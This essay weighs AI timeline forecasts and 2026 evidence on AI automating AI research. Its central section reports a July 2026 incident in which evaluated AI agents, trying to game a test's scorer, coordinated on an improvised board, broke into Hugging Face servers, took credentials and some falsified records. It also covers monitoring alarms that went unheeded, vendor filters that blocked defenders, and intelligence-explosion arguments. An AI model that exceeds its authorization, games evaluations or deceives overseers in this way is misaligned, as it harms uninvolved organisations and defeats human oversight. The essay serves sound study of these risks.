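In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then set out 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

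"AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027" agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides also agree that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They think nobody can build strong AGI entirely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world.

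Neither side expected strong AGI before 2029, but the AI 2027 forecasters came close. In November 2025, their medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. When they published the scenario, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, so even then the scenario was faster than they thought most likely.

Other shared predictions also suggest that events before 2029 may settle little. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and still sometimes fail to book a flight at the end of 2029. Benchmark performance is already well on the way to that level. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides predicted high scores, so they don't favour either. Both also expected that AI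 would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful, at least for mathematics, because by July 2026 AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The two sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and should not be the only defence. They wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and no autonomous AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, although only AI 2027 considers an intelligence explosion likely. A government could adopt these measures without deciding who is right about timelines.

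Narayanan had earlier suggested a test with a closer date. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Whether an assistant meets this test depends largely on how general "fairly general-purpose" has to be.

### What each side has said in 2026

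Narayanan and Kapoor explained in 2026 that their arguments about jobs and misuse are separate. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their argument about jobs but thought that AI's risks justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they replied that slow diffusion is a reason to expect slow effects on jobs. They argued that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. By their own account, their version of the not-soon claim does not support the low-present-risk claim.

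Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of government. They estimate that openly released models are months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. They would use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids, which they agree are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

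"AI as Normal Technology" bases its optimism about cybersecurity on history. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any person can, and defenders have made good use of them. But the change was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

The weakest part of this prescription is its reliance on governments. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at the patient work resilience requires and has taken no concrete action even on the measures both sides support. If the government doesn't improve, they expect it to turn to harsher and less effective restrictions later.

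The AI 2027 project has estimated that progress has been about 65% as fast as its scenario predicted, according to a post on the blog Second Thoughts. But it estimated that the amount by which AI speeds up AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had forecast for that point. The second figure matters more because the scenario's whole argument depends on this feedback. The shortfall doesn't refute the scenario, since the feedback could start late and still accelerate out of control, and AI companies have made stronger claims about their own systems in 2026. A commenter on the same blog thought stories about businesses struggling to use AI should count for little compared with the rapid growth in AI revenue. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

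### Cotra's yardstick for takeoff

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks arguments about AI risk are still mostly about timelines, but no longer about when AGI will arrive. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suggests that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. Karpathy fits this description, and the sceptics in the 2023 study also expected a long delay between AI's abilities and its effects.

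The speed of takeoff from AGI to superintelligence is hard to measure because both terms are vague, so Cotra proposes a measure based on physical technology. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

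On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI must also automate chip-making and the rest of the physical work behind AI, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect AI to speed up science only modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down.

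Let r be the number of years of technological progress per calendar year. A country with a six-month lead in AI would gain a technological lead of about r/2 years, which is about seven months if r is 1.2, five years if r is 10, and two centuries if r is 400. A lead of two centuries could be enough to defeat any rival. Two people who both expect full automation of science in 2028 could therefore disagree about whether it would let one country dominate the world. Davidson's guess of five years' progress in one calendar year, mentioned earlier, was about AI research, so even if it is right, r could be barely above 1.

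Cotra also warns that weak definitions of AGI make takeoff look slower. For example, someone might expect a modest kind of AGI in 2027, full automation of science in 2037 and superintelligence in 2038. Takeoff would last 11 years if measured from the modest AGI, but only one year if measured from full automation. This person would sound like a believer in slow takeoff while expecting an extremely sudden change.

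Cotra has no survey showing how many sceptics hold the view she suspects they do. Her yardstick is still useful because it separates two questions that a date for AGI combines. It applies well to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the need for experiments on people and organisations would hold back science even with very capable AI.

### Disagreements about history

Some of these differences come from ideas about history that no benchmark can test. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and sceptics, each with strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists, such as Ray Kurzweil, consider radical change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if current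 trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

Kurzweil's argument uses a view of history in place of technical evidence. He accepts that each technology eventually stops improving, but argues that a new one always replaces it and improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. The historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly in the 1900s. From the growth of coal extraction, he predicted that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

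Fisher and Severini wrote before either AI 2027 or Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but their analysis fits both. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the old patterns of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. The AI Futures Project assumes that a technology able to do research breaks those patterns. Adams's mistake was to extend a curve without knowing what drove it, and people can make the same mistake with the slow curve of electrification.

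But part of the dispute is empirical. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, as the 17% figure shows, and how many hours people use AI at work. Better measurements could lead both sides to revise their positions, even if neither changed its view of history.

### Current forecasts compared

Headlines often set the dates below side by side. The Metaculus figures come from the forecasting website's July 2026 list of AGI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and Ord gave his in the podcast interview described earlier.

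| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median date | When made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's authors | Strong AGI, as defined in the common-ground statement | None | 2030, 2033 and 2035 | November 2025 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a fixed list of tests | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system": one system passes a harder list, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
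| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science | None | 2038 | July 2026 |

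The two Metaculus forecasts were made in the same month, but their dates are more than four years apart, almost entirely because they are for different events.

The institute's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Leaving out the condition makes these experts sound more confident of early AGI than they are.

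Definitions explain much less of the gap between the institute's panel and AI 2027. Strong AGI is at least as demanding as the panel's event, because it requires AI to match the best people, yet AI 2027 expects it 15 to 20 years earlier. The two therefore disagree about how fast AI will progress. The 2022 tournament is a reason to suspect that the institute's forecasters underestimate that pace. But the median forecasts behind AI 2027 moved to later dates during 2025, which suggests that AI 2027 overestimates it.

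Ord's forecast is about what AI will be able to do to the world, so his date could be later than someone else's date for AGI without contradicting it. His median alone also doesn't show how uncertain he is. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century, which includes every date in the table except August 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor are missing from the table because they have given no median date. But in the common-ground statement they said they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which puts strong AGI no earlier than about 2075. The AI 2027 dates in the same document fall between 2030 and 2035. Both sides used the same definition of strong AGI, so different wording cannot explain the gap of at least 40 years.

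## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The low-present-risk claim is about AI that people are already using or testing, whereas the forecasts above are about AI that nobody has built yet. An incident in July 2026 challenged that claim more than any survey had. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task on its own, using software tools. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

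### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Each task names one weakness in a practice program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible, although the designers did not intend this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

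To find out how capable the models were, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, but it had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

In August, METR, the group that measures time horizons, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning text the models produced as they worked. Out of tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 had found one another through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

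Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce their flags by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check their method and fail them. Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, said that the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers than Wijk and colleagues do, though it agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept agents attacking days after they had their flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

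Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused after reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but a different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' general inclination to help other agents and to the expected value of the research for the whole group.

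The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They acknowledge that the model made mistakes and that they can't rule out that it deliberately deceived them. This casts more doubt on the account of motives than on the figure of about 1,200 agents, which a simple text search of the transcripts supports.

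### How the companies found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team saw some of them exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to its technical report, the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

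Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when the company still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible because Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public the following day.

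### The damage

The harm was real but fairly small. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal systems. Both companies had to rebuild computers and replace credentials. But Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Slush technology conference that the agents stole no critical information.

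One agent altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed the change for inclusion, but nobody accepted it and it never reached a release. Millions of developers use the platform, so a malicious change to its published software could have spread to many other organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* warns that any company providing digital infrastructure could become a target in the same way. The agents were looking for clues about a test, and there is no indication in the reports that they wanted to reach Hugging Face's users. The incident was still a near miss because of the access they had.

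Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some of those active on the last day were copies of another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

The limited damage is weak evidence about what will happen next time. Suppose five break-ins by AI agents had all ended without serious damage, and each had the same independent chance p of causing it. The probability of that result is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 45%. The result would also fit a p of 1%, so five incidents are too few to tell a minor hazard from a large one.

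### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic also found that its own models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These break-ins caused actual harm, as the one at Hugging Face did. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

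In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That rate of about 8% depends on the tasks and tools the institute gave the agents, so it doesn't apply to ordinary use. The results show how agents can behave in tests, but not that they have hurt anyone. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the institute were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

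### Accident, misuse and unsanctioned action

An accident is harm caused by somebody's mistake, such as a badly configured test. Misuse is when a person directs an AI system to do harm, as hackers did when they used Claude for espionage in 2025. An unsanctioned action is when a system goes beyond what its operators have allowed without anyone telling it to.

The Hugging Face break-in was mainly an unsanctioned action. The test's instructions restricted each agent to one method, and the agents repeatedly mentioned that limit in their reasoning. But human mistakes contributed a great deal. OpenAI set tasks that had no solution, ran supposedly separate agents on a shared service and did not follow up on its own alarms. It had also trained some models to cooperate with other agents in certain settings, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have mistaken messages on the board for instructions.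 An agent that mistakes another agent's request for a legitimate order is less worrying than one that ignores its orders, though the intrusion at Hugging Face would have been the same in both cases.

The cause affects which remedy would work. Better isolation would have helped against both the mistakes and the unsanctioned behaviour. Restrictions on who may use a powerful model protect against misuse but would have made no difference here, because OpenAI was testing its own model on its own computers.

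### Evidence that present risk is low

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and METR's investigators think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The main model was also not available to the public. Someone who claims only that released products with working safeguards pose little risk today can therefore say that this incident doesn't refute the claim.

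However, the claim as defined at the start includes systems under test, and Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI tested this one. OpenAI also expects many other models to reach comparable abilities soon, including open-source models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers instead. A company without the staff or hardware to do that might have taken far longer to understand the attack.

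In biology, the best experimental evidence is more reassuring. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them with laboratory work, and found no significant benefit on their main measure. The result counts against the idea that a chatbot can turn anybody into a competent biologist. It is much better evidence than a model's score on a written exam, because the trial tested people doing laboratory work.

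A trial of this size could miss a substantial benefit. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% with it. If the 153 participants were split evenly, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting that doubling at the usual level of significance. The models were also a year older than those involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The trial was about misuse by beginners, so it is not evidence about unsanctioned actions by agents. Nor is a break-in by agents evidence that AI can help someone make a biological weapon.

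According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by international experts, today's systems cannot cause the most extreme danger, humanity losing control (summarised in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real systems, and resisting attempts to shut it down.

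The agents at Hugging Face partly showed some of these abilities. They gained access to real systems and worked on a joint project for several days. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, but the investigators saw only small trials of the technique, intended to fool the scorer rather than people. The attack also faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators.

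Whether the low-present-risk claim survives therefore depends mostly on what "serious" means.

| Meaning of "serious" | What the evidence from 2026 shows |
|---|---|
| A break-in at another company that would be a crime if a person did it | It happened |
| Damage spreading to many organisations | It did not happen, but agents had access that could have led to it |
| Thousands of deaths | Nothing close to it in these incidents |
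| Humanity losing control of AI | Beyond today's systems, according to the International AI Safety Report |

The first row is enough to reject the claim that present AI risk is low, in its ordinary sense, since few people would call a tool safe if it could commit a serious crime against a stranger while its owner was testing it. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls this the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* replies that little about the hack was new, and asks why this incident got so much attention when earlier ones had not. If the behaviour was already familiar, there was reason to reject the claim sooner.

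### Doubts about AGI do not answer the incident

The break-in is a counterexample to the bridge premise, described earlier with Andrew Ng's remark about Mars, that only a distant kind of AI can do serious harm. No transformative AI took part in it and no intelligence explosion preceded it, so replying that AGI is decades away does not address it.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, separates these questions. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é ‘próximo de zero’* (2026) reports that he also thinks AI is dangerous in some respects and wants break-ins by AI agents treated as crimes, even when the agents were only being tested. These views are compatible, and quoting only the first would make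 him sound unconcerned about current systems. He also has a commercial interest in how dangerous people think open models are, because his company distributes them and has agreed to a $12.93 billion takeover by Nvidia.

### From the break-in to extinction

Other commentators treated the incident as a sign that catastrophe was near. The blogger Pueyo retells the story of the escape and the attack in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, a title that suggests the real event will soon follow. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, was more guarded. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

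To get from the break-in to an imminent catastrophe, an argument needs at least these bridge premises:

- agents will soon be far more capable than they were in July 2026;
- some of them will go from cheating in tests to actions that could kill people on a huge scale;
- developers and governments will fail to stop them.

The incident supports the third premise to some extent, because OpenAI had warnings for weeks and did not stop its agents. It is weaker evidence for the first premise. It shows that AI can already find new security flaws and use them together, but one event is little evidence of the rate of progress, and the benchmarks and time horizons described earlier are better evidence of that.

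METR's report barely addresses the second premise, because its agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine this and to trace such behaviour back to particular training runs. Until somebody does, the break-in shows only that the agents would harm a company's security to cheat on a test. That is a bad sign, but it isn't evidence that they would be willing to kill.

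Cotra's "last one" also requires the next failure on this scale to be irreversible, or so well hidden that nobody learns from it. The falsified transcripts are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, and the investigators can't rule out that they missed better-hidden cases. But Hugging Face noticed the attack itself within days.

The agents' cooperation led Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to worry in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that AI systems are both better than people at coordinating and much faster. METR's evidence partly supports this, since some agents ran experiments to give the others information even though doing so was likely to ruin their own results. But the agents also got in one another's way. One complained on the board that a group had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the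 period METR studied, and the investigators could not tell how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

The 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts offers one way to judge how much the incident should change anyone's mind. Its best question was about models that can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The agents at Hugging Face acquired resources (credentials and outside accounts), but they still depended on runs that OpenAI had started, so the incident falls short of a "yes". Even a "yes" would have left the median sceptic at only about 1%.

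## The 2026 claims that AI is now building AI

The break-in at Hugging Face showed what AI agents could already do, but it was poor evidence of how fast they were improving. AI companies provided more direct evidence in 2026, when they began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In late September, 22 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, used some of these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

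An argument from such figures to an explosion has four steps:

1. AI writes most of the code at AI companies.
2. This makes their research faster.
3. The speed-up compounds, because faster research produces AI that speeds up research further.
4. The compounding becomes strong enough for progress to run away.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured themselves, using internal data. The figures on code come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, and the OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026).

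| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude (Anthropic) | Share of lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code per engineer (Anthropic) | Lines merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Research that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Share of internal AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level supervision | Under 1% in February 2026; about 1% in March; 26% in August |
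| "Automated research intern" (OpenAI) | Ability to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Reached by September 2026 |
| Agent working time (OpenAI) | Eight-hour workdays of agent running time for each workday of human labour | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

The 80% figure is, if anything, low. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, and other software generated some of the remaining lines. But lines of code don't measure research output, and Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

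The 26% is closer to what matters, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also measures Claude's share of the work, not speed. If Claude's 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The share also can't keep growing as it did between March and August, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

OpenAI's "intern" still needs a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

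### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast, and assume that coding takes up 40% of research time. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the same research now takes

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

of the time it used to, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. This is the bottleneck problem that Thorstad raised, known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Once engineers produced much more code, the people reviewing it became the new bottleneck.

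This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If they did, code output would rise by a factor of only 1.6, the same as research output. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so either the mix changed a lot or many of the extra lines were worth little.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, modelled what happens when the mix changes. Researchers can use cheap code in place of other work, for example by running two experiments instead of thinking for a day about which one to run. In his simplest model, the rise in a researcher's total output is

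U = M^β

where M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With M = 8 and an assumed β of 50%, U is 2.83. With the 40% used above, it is 2.3. The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes.

Kwa's result depends much more on the quality of the code. AI may use more lines to do the same job. If its code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment, his more detailed model gives an uplift of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be generating code they would never have bothered to write by hand, or spending more time on coding because it has become more fun. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

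Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026, 130 research employees gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In the 2025 METR experiment, programmers felt about 20% faster but were about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' overconfidence is a reason to discount the fourfold estimate, as Anthropic does. AI probably speeds up research at these companies, but nobody has measured the speedup well.

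### Anthropic's test of a twofold acceleration

In April 2026, Anthropic also reported on a stricter test: whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the overall pace of the company's AI progress. In its system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic put the acceleration "well short" of that. Most of the acceleration was in engineering, not in judging what to research.

This seems to conflict with a fourfold or even a 2.5-fold gain per researcher, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack:

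overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays constant, making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Doubling the pace of progress would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. These figures depend on one person's estimate of the exponents, but they show how a company could fail the test even if its researchers work much faster than before.

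The test deliberately leaves out growth in computing power, which also speeds up progress. Kwa gives an example in which computing power grows eightfold over two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Progress would be about five times as fast, even though AI accounts for only a doubling of the pace. The test is useful for deciding whether AI is driving the acceleration, but poorly suited to estimating how much time society has to adapt.

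Anthropic has not published its method. METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The reviewers thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. The April result is also out of date, because the share of research that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August.

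### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A one-off speed-up, however large, is not an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research must be for the gains to keep compounding. The paper calls this compounding a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute.

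They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the condition is

r × g × s > 1

where r is the percentage gain in the efficiency of AI software from 1% more research effort, g is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point, and s is the number of points gained per unit of proportional growth in efficiency. They take r to be 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year, and s to be 6.5. The feedback therefore sustains itself if g is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, one more point raises research effort by 15%, which raises efficiency by 15%, which is worth about one more point.

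Cunningham and colleagues estimate g from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to another 0.59 points, which lead to another 0.34, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.4 points.

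Every number in this calculation is uncertain, so the gap between 9% and 15% is too. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and Kwa's figure of 2.5 would lower g to about 6%. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still triple each year, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which a g of 9% would exceed. However, spending on AI agents for research has risen so fast that research inputs may now be more than tripling, which would lower r and raise the threshold again.

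An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came in the last five points, the recent value of g would be almost 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think that g is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration should eventually appear in the index, which has risen quickly but fairly steadily since 2024. This is some evidence that it had not begun by September 2026, though companies would have built most of the models tested by then before AI took on much of their research.

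### Research judgement

Full automation would also require research judgement, and Ord doubted that AI had it yet. Anthropic has three pieces of evidence that Claude is getting better at more than coding, but each has an important limit.

In the first, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training.

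The second was an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

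The third is the most relevant to judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions and had an AI judge compare the researcher's next step with the one Claude would have taken. The judge rated Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to go off course. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for an acceleration but don't mention how Anthropic chose the moments. A reader of their summary alone could conclude that Claude already has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

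OpenAI's data point the same way as the 20%. High-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce.

Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than people think. It argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company expects the acceleration to compound even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because each person will direct far more work. That is plausible, but the work left to people would limit the speed-up. Under Amdahl's law, if people kept 5% of the work and did it no faster, research could become at most 20 times as fast.

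### The argument for an explosion after full automation

Hinton and his co-authors are mainly concerned with what would happen if AI removed that ceiling by taking over all the research. The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, all writing in a personal capacity. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. Because developers can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

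Their estimate of what this workforce would achieve depends on r, the return to research effort, which also appears in Cunningham and colleagues' condition and is the ratio λ/β in the growth model described earlier. In that model, growth accelerates when r is above 1. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that they put r at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

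This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding. They estimated how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work, but the five-week figure applies only if people do none of it. Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself now could become strong enough once the work is fully automated.

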